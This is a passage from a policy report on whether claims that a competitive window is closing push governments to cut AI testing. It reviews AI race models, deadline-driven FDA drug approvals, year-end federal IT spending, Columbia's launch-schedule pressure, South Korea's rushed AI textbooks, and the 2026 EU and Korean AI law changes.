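| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
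| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

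Closing-window arguments often include the claim that a leader's rivals are close behind. If A wrongly believed that B's capability was 1.5, the same reasoning would lead it to cut its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%. The model doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that any information the teams have is correct, but the case fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race can do harm even when there is no race.

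These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions slow development and that fewer precautions lead to more disasters, so the model can't be evidence for either assumption.

### Why a short race favors cutting corners

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) made the length of the race the main variable in *To regulate or not*. Two teams work through a number of steps toward a large prize and share a smaller income along the way. A team that ignores safety saves money and moves faster (s stands for speed in this model, not safety), but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

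| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps needed to win | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| B | Prize for winning | 10,000 |
| b | Income that the teams share at each step | 4 |
| c | Cost of safety at each step | 1 |
| s | Speed of an unsafe team, if a safe team's speed is 1 | 1.5 |
| p_r | Chance that a team that always ignores safety loses everything | 0.6 |
| p_fo | Chance at each step that others discover the unsafe work, so the team earns nothing for that step | 0.1 |

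In the simulations, 100 teams race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some are always safe and some never are. Others start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous step. Leaving out this last group, which doesn't change the main result for short races, a team's average payoff per step is:

| Steps needed | The team's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
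|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Safe | 51 | 0.8 |
| 100 | Unsafe | 61 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | Safe | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | Unsafe | 0.87 | 0.80 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per step and matters far more than the regular income. If both teams were safe, each would earn 51. But each team does better by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does, so both ignore it and earn 31 each. In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the teams depend on their regular income. Ignoring safety would risk that income for too little gain, so each team does better by being safe, whatever its rival does.

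The condition under which safe play survives a short race follows from the same payoffs. Ignore the regular income and count the prize as 1 per step. A safe team gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets (1 − p_r)s against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, safety earns more when 1/2 is greater than (3/2)(1 − p_r)s, which means

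p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Teams as a group do better if all are safe at a lower level of risk, when p_r > 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 78% and 33%. Between them, unsafe teams take over although everyone would do better if all were safe, and Han and colleagues want regulation in this range. Above 78%, teams are careful without regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think safety rules would do harm, because the extra speed is worth the risk. When more than two teams race, the range that needs regulation grows, and the range where teams are careful without it disappears.

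They also found that teams in a long race can be too careful. If the risk is low, the teams would gain from more speed, and they suggest that regulators should then encourage risk-taking. People who want countries to hurry could cite this finding, but the calculation counts only the teams' payoffs and leaves out harm to other people, such as claimants harmed by a faulty benefits system.

The model also assumes that a safe team doesn't get the prize when its unsafe rival suffers a setback, which may make caution look worse than it is. If the safe team could carry on and collect the prize, its payoff against an unsafe rival in the short race would rise from 0.8 to about 60, and being safe would be the better reply.

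A closing-window claim is in effect a claim that W is small. Even if it is false, anyone who believes it has the same reason to ignore safety as someone in a race that really is short. Han and colleagues left such claims out of the model but expect that they could strongly influence a race.

### Why a buyer is in a different position

In both models, there is one big prize, and a team gets closer to it by skipping safety work. Neither condition holds for a state that only buys AI. If one country's tax office launches an assistant in March and another's follows in September, the second country still gets an assistant, perhaps a cheaper one.

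In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's precautions are also useless unless the team wins. But a ministry's tests protect its citizens whatever other countries do, so a buyer has more reason to test than a developer in either model, and much less reason to stop testing because others are hurrying. The models apply better to firms trying to catch up, such as LG, and to the developers whose systems the ministry buys.

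Officials who are not racing anyone can still cut tests to meet a launch date or spend a budget before it expires. The evidence for this comes from outside AI.

### Drug reviews that ended just before the deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has promised in return to decide more quickly whether to approve new medicines. It aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

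In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline with other drugs. They reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others later had severe safety problems, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data for 1993 to 2005 showed problems with 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. This made the near-deadline drugs about three times as likely to have problems, rather than almost five times. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about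 8 points, so it is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

A harder objection than the counting errors is that reviewers take longer over drugs with unclear results, so these drugs are more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. They might have caused more problems even if the FDA had taken another year to review them.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question with data from a longer period. They counted more kinds of safety problems, including safety alerts and major label changes, and in some analyses compared near-deadline drugs with similar drugs the FDA approved at other times. They found that decisions clustered just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They consider the link causal, with the usual caveats for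 a non-experimental study. Matching can correct only for recorded differences between drugs, so it weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it.

The companies' clinical trials come before the application, so the deadline did not shorten them. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that it left less time for the last part of the review, when officials settle what the label will tell doctors and how to manage the known risks. In an AI program, the equivalent would be the final weeks before a launch, when someone has to write the instructions for staff, decide which cases a person must check and plan how to switch the system off. A program could complete its evaluation on time and still do this work badly.

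An agency might also have a good reason to knowingly accept worse decisions. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the punishment, such as a smaller budget, comes soon. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and people may never trace it to the rushed review. By 2008, company fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, so its managers had a strong reason to keep the companies and Congress satisfied.

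Carpenter and colleagues link the safety problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalizations, adverse reactions and deaths. They acknowledge that the benefits of faster decisions might outweigh this harm, since patients who need a drug suffer while they wait. The evidence therefore doesn't prove that the deadlines did more harm than good.

### Computer projects bought in the last week of the year

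Most American government agencies lose any money they haven't committed by September 30, when the budget year ends. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. A former purchasing official on the West Coast said he got a call from the East Coast at 9 p.m. every September 30, when the year had just ended there, asking whether he could buy anything in the three hours he had left.

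Liebman and Mahoney used ratings of 686 large computer projects worth $130 billion to find out whether hurried purchases turned out worse. The rating runs from 0 to 10 and combines cost, punctuality and a judgment by the agency's chief information officer.

| Share with a rating below 4 | Last week of the year | Rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
| By money spent | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| By number of projects | 10.6% | 5.7% |

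The two rows differ because a few of the low-rated projects were very large. About 96 projects began in the last week, so only around ten of them had low ratings. Even so, the difference remained after Liebman and Mahoney controlled for agency, year and project type. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for money committed in the last week.

They checked several other explanations. The drop was similar among projects from the same purchasing office, which suggests that it doesn't come from the least competent officials leaving their purchases until the end. It was also about the same where the chief information officer had arrived too recently to remember much of the rush, which suggests that officers weren't marking projects down because they remembered it. The ratings covered only projects that were still running, and agencies may have already canceled the worst ones.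 If so, the real drop is larger.

It is less clear how the deadline caused the damage. Agencies may save their least useful projects for the end and buy them only if money is left over, or officials may have too little time for each contract. There is some evidence for a shortage of time. The share of spending on competitive contracts with only one bidder rose by 1.7 percentage points, from about 20%, but the share awarded without any competition hardly changed.

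The ratings measure whether a project seems likely to achieve its goals, not whether it is safe. The low scores came almost entirely from the chief information officers' judgments, because year-end projects did no worse on cost or punctuality. The deadline applied to signing the contract, so the agency could still test the system for years afterward. These results are good evidence that officials in a hurry buy worse systems, but weaker evidence that they test them less.

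The US Justice Department can carry unspent IT funds over into the next year, and it had no year-end surge in IT spending and no drop in quality. This evidence is encouraging but comes from one agency and a small number of contracts. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that letting all agencies carry funds over would be worth up to 13% of the budgets concerned, and that giving agencies three extra months to spend their funds would bring almost three-quarters of that gain. A government worried about rushed AI purchases could allow funds to carry over without settling whether any window is closing.

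### The space shuttle and February 19, 2004

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that pressure to meet a deadline had affected how managers dealt with foam.

NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, completing the core of the American part of the station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA believed it would lose support in the White House and Congress if it missed the date. The plan was realistic when managers approved it in 2001. But repeated delays used up the spare time and the date did not change, until NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers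 a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

The Board describes what NASA did to gain time:

- The station's managers reduced the testing of Node 2 and did more of the remaining work in parallel.
- The shuttle's managers cut back structural inspections and put off some other requirements.
- Managers planned work over the winter holidays and prepared to add a third shift.
- Seven flight controllers worked on Columbia's last mission without current certification, because their managers had postponed the renewal or not noticed that it was due.

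Adding a shift doesn't have to reduce the safety margin, although tired people make mistakes. Cutting tests and inspections does.

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. Specialists recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged NASA to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every known earlier loss of this kind that way. This time managers instead assigned an "action", which had a due date but did not hold up any flight. They set the date for December 5, after the next launch, then moved it to after Columbia's mission. A safety office report estimated a 99% chance of losing no foam from that area, but the Board later counted losses on about 10% of flights.

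The date may not deserve all the blame. Columbia was not flying to the space station. Foam had been coming off since the first shuttle flight in 1981, and each safe landing made it look more like a maintenance problem than a danger. Crew members already on the station were also close to a 180-day limit on their stay, which gave NASA a safety reason to launch the next shuttle on time. Several senior managers denied undue pressure. Workers disagreed, and the investigators concluded that most of the evidence supported the workers. But the investigators wrote only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision about the foam.

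By December 2002 NASA's managers thought the launch would most likely be one to two months late, but they kept the target date. They were accepting more risk for a date they probably couldn't meet. One employee told the Board that February 19 "just seemed like an arbitrary date", and another didn't know what would happen if NASA missed it.

The physicist Richard Feynman had described something similar after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. When engineers cannot keep up with a launch schedule, he wrote, they find apparently logical reasons to relax the standards so that flights still qualify in time. Relaxed standards are hard to see from outside, because an AI program could run every test on its list but lower the score needed to pass.

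### How a belief becomes a deadline

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. A closing-window claim may have neither. President Lee gave no date in his 2025 warning. Snabe gave Europe until May 2028 at the latest to catch up, but no official will lose a budget or a job if it doesn't.

So a closing-window argument probably has little effect on testing until someone turns it into a launch date, a spending limit or a contract with penalties. Node 2 is the closest of the three cases to a closing window, because NASA acted on a belief about what politicians would do. That belief affected testing through a schedule that managers had to defend every month. In an AI program, researchers should look at who set the date, what happens to the people who miss it, and whether anyone can move it. When South Korea's national computing center fell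 behind, for example, the completion date moved from 2027 to 2028, so nobody had to cut tests to open in 2027.

A deadline also has no effect if it leaves enough time. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a university that allows professors 30 minutes to grade a paper, which doesn't affect those who already finish in 15. A window that closes in three years should likewise leave room for a six-month pilot, but only if the earlier work goes to plan. Suppose a ministry has 18 months and plans to spend 12 building a system and 6 testing it. If building takes 16 months and the launch date stays fixed, a one-third overrun in building cuts testing time by two-thirds, even if nobody decides that testing is unimportant.

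It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller for AI than for drugs. American law requires a drug company to run clinical trials before applying for approval, so even a hurried review starts with a good deal of evidence. A ministry that buys a chatbot may have no legal duty to test it, so haste could remove the only serious check. But the ministry can correct or withdraw a chatbot within hours if it notices a fault, while a patient can't undo the effects of a drug, though this advantage is much smaller if the system has already refused thousands of people a benefit.

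The three cases also differ in how well they isolate the deadline's effect. The studies of drugs and computer projects compare hurried decisions with other decisions. The Columbia investigation shows in detail how a deadline can reduce a safety margin, but it can't show how often that happens, because it began with a disaster and nobody investigates equally rushed flights that landed safely as thoroughly.

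People could also have changed all three deadlines. But if a window really is closing, a ministry that postpones its launch to finish testing may lose an opportunity that no official can restore.

A government could make the effect of deadlines on AI testing much easier to measure by publishing each system's test plan before anyone announces a launch date, and later publishing what the testers did. With records for a few hundred systems, researchers could count the tests that officials shortened, postponed or dropped, and compare systems that launched close to a promised date with those that had time to spare. As in the drug studies, the comparison would be complicated by difficult systems, which run late and also need more testing. The original plans would help with this by showing how difficult each system looked before its launch date was announced.

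## South Korea's AI textbooks: a rushed program in detail

South Korea's AI textbooks have a partial public record of this kind. The Education Ministry published its timetable 21 months before the launch, including a six-month trial in schools, and the state auditor later examined what happened. The textbooks were software that estimated what each student knew, chose exercises to match and showed the results to the teacher. Schools began using them in March 2025, and five months later parliament removed their legal status as textbooks.

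### From announcement to downgrade

Education Minister Lee Ju-ho had named 2025 as the starting year for the AI textbooks by December 2022, according to Han's *Lee Ju-ho "Basic Academic Skills Are Human Rights"*. The ministry put the date in its annual work plan in January 2023 and published the details that June in *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안* (2023). Private publishers would develop the books and state institutes would review them. The first books would cover mathematics, English and computer science in four grades, and other grades and subjects would follow by 2028.

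| Step | Planned in June 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Call for submissions | August 2023 | August 31, 2023, but key technical standards came in December |
| Approval of the books | August 2024 | November 29, 2024 |
| Trial in schools | September 2024 to February 2025 | Twelve days scheduled in January 2025 |
| Use in class | March 2025 | March 2025 |

Approval came three months late but the launch date stayed the same, which left less time for the trial. Selecting textbooks and negotiating subscription fees then took more time, and the ministry changed the trial dates three times, as Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times*.

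The ministry was willing to slow down on later subjects. When it approved 76 books in November 2024, it dropped Korean and home economics from the program and postponed social studies and science by a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics*. The heads of the regional education offices had asked for changes to these subjects but supported the 2025 launch.

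Days later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament impeached him. The ministry had planned to make every school use the books, but in January 2025 it made them voluntary for a year. In June, Lee Jae-myung won the presidency after promising to downgrade them. Parliament downgraded them on August 4 by passing a new version of a bill that an acting president had vetoed (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*).

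The share of schools using the books fell from 37% in the first semester to 19% in the second, according to the technology publication Rest of World. The government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) on the program, including equipment and teacher training, and the publishers had spent about 800 billion won ($567 million). Schools can use the tablets for other things, so not all of this money was wasted.

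### The fifteen months saved

In January 2025 the lawmaker Kang Kyung-sook, who opposed the program, asked the minister in parliament why it had been so rushed. She compared the time taken for AI textbooks with the usual time for printed ones:

| Stage | Print | AI | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months | 6 |
| Review | 9 months | 3 months | 6 |
| Preparation | 6 months | 3 months | 3 |
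| Total | 33 months | 18 months | 15 |

Her figures for the AI books fit the dates of the call, the approval and the launch. The whole process took 45% less time than for print textbooks, but the review stage took 67% less. If the ministry had shortened every stage in proportion, reviewers would have had almost five months.

At the ministry's request, a state foundation that reviews mathematics textbooks had studied how to shorten the review. Its report, *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (2023), proposed that publishers check their own content and submit the results, and that reviewers combine two stages of their work. The ministry included versions of both proposals in its review plan.

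The ministry also suggested skipping the inspection of sample copies. The foundation worried that the shorter schedule left too little time for review, but it thought skipping the inspection was acceptable because a later trial in schools could catch remaining faults. That trial was then shortened to a few days.

The comparison with print makes the review look somewhat worse than it was. The ministry added a technical review, which printed books do not need, and publishers can correct an online book after its release. But the technical review also gave reviewers more to examine in a third of the time.

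### What the auditors found

The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings on December 17, 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, it found that the ministry had moved to full introduction without a pilot, so the auditor evidently did not count the days in January as one. Even the six-month trial in the original plan would barely have qualified as a pilot, because schools were to choose their books in its first two months. The trial's results could have led to corrections, but they would have come late for canceling the launch.

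The ministry decided to introduce the books after seven internal meetings, without seeking outside opinions. It later held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings on its plans, but did not ask students, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the books, or whether to make them compulsory. In July 2023 it invited all three groups to a useful workshop on how the books should work, but it had already made the main decisions.

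Publishers also had to start work without key technical standards. The ministry issued these in December 2023, more than three months into a development period of about twelve months, and publishers then had to redesign their systems. The auditors said this raised concerns about delays and lower quality. The rush probably slowed development as well as reducing quality.

The auditors then measured use from March to May 2025 in schools that had chosen the books. On average, only 8.1% of students used them on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. A student who opened the book once a week would have passed the ten-day threshold.

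The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at these schools in July. They found that 85.5% had never used the books or had stopped, and that only 5.4% of those in high schools were still using them. The most common reason for not using the books, which 53% gave, was that they were digital copies of the printed ones with little added benefit.

The ministry's June 2023 plan had already listed low use among the weaknesses of its earlier digital textbooks, along with too little difference from print. In 2022, between 8.7% and 15.2% of students had opened those books, depending on school level. If 37% of schools took the AI books and 40% of their students logged in at least once, about 15% of all students in the relevant grades tried them. This is a rough estimate, because schools differ in size and the figures cover different periods, but it suggests that the new books reached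 not many more students than the old ones.

Funding was also unsettled at the launch. The ministry told the regional education offices, without consulting them first, that it expected them to pay the subscription fees. The fees were estimated to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, for a total of 2.8 trillion over four years.

### "World's first" and the "golden time"

Officials used the language of a closing window. In a June 2023 interview, the minister said that "now is the 'golden time' for change" (Park and Cho, 2023, *Minister turns to AI classes to cool competition in education*). Koreans use "golden time" for the short period in which rescuers can still save a life. He used the phrase again when the ministry announced the approved books in November 2024.

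His explanation does not support a deadline, however. He said having fewer students had made it easier to focus on each one. Enrollment was going to keep falling, so by this reasoning the change would have been even easier a few years later.

Officials also stressed that South Korea would be first. Vice Minister Jang Sang-yoon called the program the world's first of its kind in a July 2023 article, *AI digital textbooks* (Jang, 2023). He acknowledged that there were therefore "no precedents to draw lessons from", called for a thorough examination, and promised six months of use in schools before the launch. He seems to have understood that being first was a reason for a longer trial, but wanting to be first also gives a government a reason not to postpone.

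In its February plan, *디지털 기반 교육혁신 방안* (2023), the ministry timed the AI textbooks to match a new national curriculum, which was due to reach the same grades in 2025 and the remaining grades by 2027. The ministry complained that public schools were changing slowly while private companies adopted new technology quickly, and it called for bold action, but it did not say that an opportunity would end.

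The curriculum made 2025 a convenient start date, but it does not explain why the ministry could not move that date. Schools were to choose AI books separately from printed ones and use both for three years, so the AI books could have started later. The ministry postponed the AI books for social studies and science without postponing the curriculum.

Yoon's term may have mattered more. In January 2023 the ministry said it would focus on completing its education reforms within his term (Yoo, 2023, *Ministry of Education's 2023 Work Report*). The term would have ended in May 2027, two months after the last of the planned elementary and middle school grades were due to start using the textbooks.

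The urgent language may have helped officials defend the 2025 date, but there is little evidence that it was the reason for the date. The minister had chosen 2025 at least six months before he spoke of a golden time. He may have believed in one all along, but the planning documents contain no evidence that he did.

### Other explanations for the failure

The change of president explains the end of the program better than it explains the low use, because the auditors measured use before the June election. However, teachers may already have been reluctant to learn a system that the next government might abolish.

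Politics influenced which schools adopted the books. In conservative Daegu, 98% of schools adopted them in at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. But *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’* (진, 2025) reports that only 7% to 14% of Daegu's students logged in, depending on the grade, according to figures that a lawmaker opposed to the program took from ministry data. Some Daegu schools may have adopted the books under pressure, as the lawmaker alleged, which would help explain the low use.

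Many parents and teachers opposed the program from the start. In 2024 a parents' petition against the books gathered 56,505 signatures, mostly out of concern about the effects of digital devices. A longer review might not have satisfied these parents. Other objections were about the rush. In a teachers' union survey, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers said the training was insufficient. The union was suing the minister over the program, and its respondents may not have been typical, but the figure is hard to dismiss entirely.

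The books may also have been a weak idea that more time would not have saved. A student on Jeju Island told Rest of World that technical problems delayed all his classes. More testing might have prevented those delays, but he also found that the lessons weren't tailored to his level, and nobody knows whether another six months would have fixed that. Either way, a pilot in a few dozen schools could have shown that students weren't using the books before publishers and the government had spent so much on them.

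The ministry had tried out the general idea by arranging for about 300 schools in 2023, and more in 2024, to use commercial AI teaching software. Among 1,049 students, the average score for using learning strategies rose from 3.55 to 3.86, and the average for self-regulation rose from 3.59 to 3.71. These gains are modest, and students may improve in these areas over a school year without AI. The software was also a different product from the textbooks.

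### Teachers and publishers who defended the books

Some teachers liked the textbooks. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, told Rest of World that the books saved time and helped struggling students, and that children enjoyed the games and rewards. He still thought the program had failed because "everything was rushed", and would have tested the books first and then introduced them gradually.

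In a survey by the Korea Textbook Association and the publishers, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful (Financial News, *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"*, 2025). This group probably excludes teachers who disliked the books and stopped using them. The result is compatible with the auditors' survey if a small minority of teachers found a good use for the books.

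The publishers say that they followed the country's security rules and stored no personal data about students. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing argues that the books help students who struggle with Korean, have disabilities or live in rural areas, and that the issue became too political. The publishers also have a fair complaint about the government. They invested when it was saying that every school would have to use the books, and it gave them the technical standards late.

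### Which safeguards shrank

Among the usual measures of safety margin, the review period and the school trial shrank most. Reviewers may also have become less independent, since they could draw on publishers' checks of their own textbooks. The June 2023 plan set aside 4.1 billion won to run the review and build a system for technical checks. This was 16% of the early budget of 25 billion won, but only about 0.3% of what the government eventually spent on the program. The true share spent on review and testing is probably higher, because the ministry may have paid for more testing later.

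The program kept or added other safeguards. Besides the new technical review, publishers had to follow guidelines on students' privacy and security. The AI books were also easy to withdraw because every class still had printed ones. When parliament downgraded the AI books, publishers lost their market and schools lost their subscription money, but lessons could continue. Replacing print completely, which the ministry was considering for 2028 or later, would have removed this safeguard.

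The documented failures are mostly poor quality, low use and wasted money. Students and teachers also complained of factual errors and extra work. Critics feared data leaks and harm from more screen time, but the audit's reported findings include no leaks or injured children. This is weak evidence that the books were safe, because so many students never logged in.

The auditors asked the ministry to pilot new kinds of textbooks, to set technical standards before inviting submissions, and to consult the regional education offices before assigning them the cost. The ministry could have set the standards and consulted the offices without delaying the launch much if it had started in early 2023. A real pilot would have taken at least a semester, and probably a year to give publishers time to act on the results.

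## What happened to AI safety laws, institutes and budgets

South Korea's education ministry reduced the safeguards in a single program. A government can reduce safeguards in many programs at once by changing the laws that cover them, the institutes that test AI, or the funding for testing. Between 2024 and 2026, several governments outside the AI frontier postponed legal duties on AI or dropped plans for them. They often cited competitiveness, but they also had other reasons, and some added safeguards at the same time.

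### The European Union's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess students or help decide who gets benefits. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and changed the dates.

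| Rule | Old start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 | New rule |

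The official reason is that technical standards were late. A standard turns a duty such as sufficient accuracy into checks a company can carry out, and without one the company has to guess what will satisfy an inspector. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) adds that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. It maintains that the changes do not lower the level of protection.

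The standards were late. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the committee drafting them had indicated that the full set might not be available before December 2026. The European Commission therefore proposed in November 2025 to tie the duties to the standards. For stand-alone systems, the duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the support they needed, and in December 2027 at the latest. If the Commission had confirmed this in December 2026, the duties would have begun in June 2027. Parliament and the Council instead set December 2027 as the start date for every company. On this timetable, late standards account for ten months of the 16-month delay. The other six months gave companies a fixed date to plan for and allowed for further delays to the standards.

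Supporters of the delay also argued that Europe needed to be more competitive. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report on the subject in 2024. A year later he said that the high-risk rules "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The lateness of the standards was a reason to wait for them, but Draghi had doubts about the rules themselves. *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech* (Markeviciute, 2025) lists the pause beside his calls for deeper reform of data protection and for "Buy European" procurement. When the Council adopted the Omnibus on June 29, 2026, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step "towards a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

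It is hard to tell how much the fear of falling behind contributed, because any one of several pressures might have been enough. SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025) names that fear and heavy lobbying by industry as the reasons the Commission was considering a pause. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* adds American threats of high tariffs, and cites an estimate that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels had grown by a third in two years, to €151 million a year.

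Parliament and the Council also loosened duties that did not depend on the late standards, so the delay can't explain the whole law. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though customers use it in a high-risk field, still has to register it, but the public entry will no longer give the provider's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, objects that this makes such decisions harder to check.

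The Union had earlier adopted the Act's duties for general-purpose models despite race arguments against them. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in late 2023. In a joint paper, they argued for self-regulation so that European companies could carry Europe's voice and values "in the global race of AI". France had itself proposed extending the Act to such models 18 months earlier. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, was warning that high compliance costs could kill it.

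### A closing window that the law created

The AI Act gives providers a reason to launch early. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling identical units afterward without meeting those duties. Suppose two companies finish similar hiring tools in November 2027. One launches on December 1 and can still sell the same tool in 2030 without a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the rules. The other spends an extra month on testing, launches in January and has to meet every duty.

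The exemption for older systems creates a real closing window with an exact date, and it rewards companies that test less. The original Act already contained this exemption, so the Omnibus moved the date but did not create the incentive, although EDRi blames the postponement for it. The exemption ends when the provider changes the design significantly, so it is worth less for AI, which suppliers change often, than for products such as lifts. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a welfare office could still run an exempt system for 32 months after the duties begin for new ones.

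Lawmakers had a real deadline too, because the original duties would have applied if they had missed August 2, 2026. So they separated the AI amendments from a larger package and hurried them through. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, complains that the process took only seven months and included no impact assessment. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that its wider simplification plans could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. Without an impact assessment, lawmakers had no comparable estimate of the harm a 16-month delay might do to job applicants or people claiming benefits. The deadline did speed up the decision, and the rush apparently led lawmakers to skip a safeguard, although they were rushing a law rather than a product.

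### What the Omnibus added or left alone

European lawmakers also moved fast to protect people with the new ban. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EDRi supports the ban's aim but thinks lawmakers rushed it, and would have preferred the Act's regular procedure for reviewing prohibitions.

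The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, more power over systems built on general-purpose models. It kept the requirement that certain organizations assess how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that stricter rules for AI in credit scoring and in health and life insurance remain, though the consumer group regrets the delay. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls the law harmful deregulation but concedes that many of the worst proposals failed, including one to abolish the registration duty for providers that exempt themselves.

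At least one change that critics dislike could improve testing by letting more companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. EDRi's privacy concerns are reasonable, but a company that doesn't know which applicants belong to a minority will struggle to find out whether its hiring tool treats them worse.

### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative or "high-impact" AI, and operators of high-impact systems must prepare risk plans and provide human oversight. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year in which the science ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

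Industry had asked for a longer grace period, using the closing-window phrase "golden time" as part of its appeal. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that a parliamentary hearing in February 2025 produced a call for two to three years of grace. The education minister had used the same phrase for his textbooks. The government granted at least one year but refused to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

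Companies also had an ordinary reason to want more time, because the detailed rules were late. The ministry had promised a draft by the end of June 2025 but published it on September 8, four and a half months before the law took effect. In a December survey, 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the cyber-policy researcher Seungmin Helen Lee attributes the grace period to companies' requests and to Europe's delays. If Europe's delays influenced the ministry, this is a mild case of countries loosening rules in response to one another. But the ministry raised the possibility of a grace period in September, two months before the European Commission formally proposed its postponement.

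Critics think the law was weak from the start. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents in which officials intended an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the European Union's maximum is €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. Special safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Min wrote about the September draft and expected a grace period of several years, so the ministry has so far been somewhat stricter than he feared.

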